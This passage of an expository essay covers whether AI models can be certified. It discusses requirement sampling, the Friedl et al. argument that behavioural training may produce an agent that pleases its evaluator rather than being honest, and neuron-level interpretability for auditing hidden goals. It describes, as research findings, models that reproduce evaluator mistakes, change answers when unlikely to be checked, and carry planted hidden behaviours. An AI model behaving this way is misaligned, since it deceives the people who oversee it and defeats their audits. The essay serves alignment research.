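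Developers who only need a yes-or-no answer can use a test that requires less testing data. The tester accepts the model only if its measured loss is within the threshold on every sampled requirement. With 600 requirements and 35 examples of each, a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of requirements would pass at most 5% of the time. This is close to the rule of three, applied to requirements instead of inputs. If ε is the share of violated requirements to detect (here 1%), the test needs 6/ε requirements instead of 3/ε because, with so few examples of each, it could miss up to half of the violations by chance. The test can also reject a good model, since one exactly at a threshold may fail by chance.

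### Why the NLP tests were not a random sample

These guarantees hold only for the distribution that the requirements came from, and only if the tester drew them independently. Researchers instead wrote the NLP tests from shared suspicions, often after reading one another's papers, so the tests were not independent draws. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences for question answering, HANS for inference and PAWS for paraphrase detection all target reliance on word overlap. Negation also came up repeatedly, in SNLI, FEVER and the argument task.

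Suppose that 600 requirements came from ten suspicions, and that a model satisfying one requirement based on a suspicion would satisfy all the others based on it. The 600 tests would then amount to ten draws. Even with no measurement noise, the bound from (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 is about 26%, not 1%. That figure is still too favourable, because the ten suspicions are the ones people found easiest to think of, while the calculation treats them as a random sample of everything that could go wrong.

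Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate the requirements. A fixed generator that made each one with fresh randomness would satisfy the independence assumption, and developers could state exactly which distribution they had sampled. That distribution might still not represent their intentions. The paper mentions two open problems, near-duplicates and blind spots that the generator shares with the model it tests. For example, a generator trained on the published literature might produce many tests for negation and word overlap.

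### Ambiguous environments

Even a perfect sample of requirements would show only how a model behaves. Korbinian Friedl and colleagues explain in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why a model's behaviour in training may not identify its objective.

Let *U* be the objective that training rewards and *V* some other objective. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A training environment is ambiguous between *U* and *V* if, in every distribution used for training, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Hubinger and colleagues' maze, where every door is red, is ambiguous between "reach a door" and "reach something red" as long as nothing else in it is red. *V* substantially diverges from *U* if there is some other distribution where every policy that is optimal for *V* scores very badly on *U*. Mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors could be such a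 distribution.

The paper's lemma concerns a training strategy that might produce any agent that acts optimally throughout training. If the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *V*, such a strategy may produce an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for *V* everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent also acts optimally for *U* in training, so the strategy might produce it. In the other distribution, it still pursues *V* and does very badly according to *U*.

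Friedl and colleagues apply this to honesty. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most likely to be true. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken signal gives an honest but false answer. Developers cannot observe what an agent considers likely, so they reward answers that an evaluator marks as correct. An agent can then earn that reward with either of two objectives, giving the answer it considers most likely to be true or giving the answer the evaluator will accept.

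If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will learn to reproduce them instead of being honest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, the environment is ambiguous between the two objectives, and the lemma applies. The paper concludes that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The formal result assumes the strategy is indifferent between capable agents, meaning that it could produce any of them as far as the developers know.

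### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out certainty but not high probability. It would still hold even if training produced a dishonest agent only once in a million runs. A certificate needs only an error bound, so the theorem does not show that certification is impossible.

The bound cannot come from behaviour in training alone. If an honest agent and an evaluator-pleasing one would give the same answers in training, seeing those answers does not change the odds between them. The bound would have to come from knowing which of the two training tends to produce. A better understanding of inductive bias could provide this knowledge, and it would also remove the theorem's assumption of indifference. But researchers do not yet agree on what training favours, as the argument over counting possible schemers shows.

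Developers can also reduce the ambiguity by observing facts they would otherwise have to infer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, developers who train a model to judge computer code could plant subtle bugs that their engineers would miss. The developers would know the correct answer even where an engineer would be wrong, so these examples would separate the two objectives. But such examples can reveal only the alternative objective they were designed to detect, and Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

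The theorem also covers only strategies that depend on behaviour. Two agents that give identical answers might work differently inside, and Friedl and colleagues leave it to future work to use such differences as feedback.

### Can researchers now read a model's neurons?

Research on neurons in language models from October and November 2026 has made looking inside models seem more promising. Neurons are the individual units in the layers that process each token separately. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its activation, to a running total that later layers take as input. Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model was active for pictures of both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

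Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was mostly a misreading to see neurons as mixtures of unrelated jobs. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Many jobs that looked unrelated turned out to be related. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job.

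Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by measuring neurons' effects on a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately written descriptions capture what neurons do. They had AI agents study and describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

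These are large advances on 2023, when an automated project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. But they were not designed to establish which objective a model has learned, and they leave gaps that matter for that purpose. In a model with a million neurons, 2% to 4% of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000. If the neurons involved in a proxy goal were among them, the labels on the other poles would not reveal the goal. Some mechanisms also do not depend mainly on neurons, such as the shortcut that Eshuijs and colleagues found in GPT-2, which ran through attention heads. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably do not pack unrelated features together, but expects the running total between layers to do so. In that case, neuron labels might not explain everything stored there.

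Scale is another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if all those neurons were labelled correctly, nobody could check by hand how they combined.

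A small average rise in loss can also hide large rises on a few tokens. If the average loss were 2, a rise of 2.9% would be 0.058. That could be a slight rise on every token, or a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred and no change on the rest. On those few tokens, the probability of the correct token would typically fall by a factor of about 330.

Neuron labels also depend on the texts researchers use to study the neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns the model has to learn on the spot. A label based on ordinary text may be accurate for ordinary text but wrong for the unusual situation in which a proxy goal would appear. The same limit applies to 3,000 clean trials. Tigges and colleagues did go beyond their sample in one respect, by writing passages that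 made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in fine-tuned models with those in the original versions, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models scored lower on questions about it, but most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a behavioural test alone would have been misleading. However, the comparison needs an earlier version without the behaviour, and developers may not have one if a goal developed gradually throughout training.

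### From labels to causes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, calls the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested". To support a claim about a model's objective, researchers would need to explain what causes its actions, and a list of labelled features only begins to do that.

The account would have to describe what each component does as well as when it is active. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John", so someone reading only that description would miss the neuron's effect.

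It would also have to explain how the components combine to choose an action. A feature labelled "coin" in a CoinRun agent would show that the agent can detect coins, but not that its objective is to reach them. Even a component that appears to represent value can be misleading. The critic in Langosco and colleagues' agent had learned a different proxy from the one the actor learned.

Researchers then need to check that the explanation leaves out nothing important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a completeness test in which they keep the components named in the explanation, replace the values of all the others with samples from a baseline distribution, and see whether the model still behaves the same way. According to the book, a minimal explanation can leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs. Suppose 100 neurons produce honest answers on ordinary questions,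 while another ten change the answer when nobody is likely to check it. If the test includes only ordinary questions, an explanation that names just the 100 neurons will pass.

A convincing explanation also has to fit the evidence better than the alternatives do. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions shown. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that common interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An auditor who thinks a model contains a representation of its goal should therefore run the same search on an untrained network and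 check whether a different goal would explain the measurements equally well.

Finally, the account would need a bound that covers inputs nobody has tried. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate a model's layers using features that people can interpret. In five families of open models, small changes to the input that barely affected its meaning changed which features were dominant, and so changed the apparent explanation. The paper also calculates a bound on how far a replacement network can depart from the original for every input in a specified set. This bound guarantees a degree of faithfulness in the explanation, but it doesn't establish whether the model's objective is the right one.

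Internal evidence could be useful well before it is complete, because it might distinguish models that behave identically. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a proxy goal or the intended objective, and an internal test detects 60% of proxy goals but raises a false alarm on 5% of models with the intended objective. A clean result would raise the probability of the intended objective from 50% to about 70%. Developers do not know the real detection and false-alarm rates, and they cannot get them from AuditBench's results, which are for planted behaviours.
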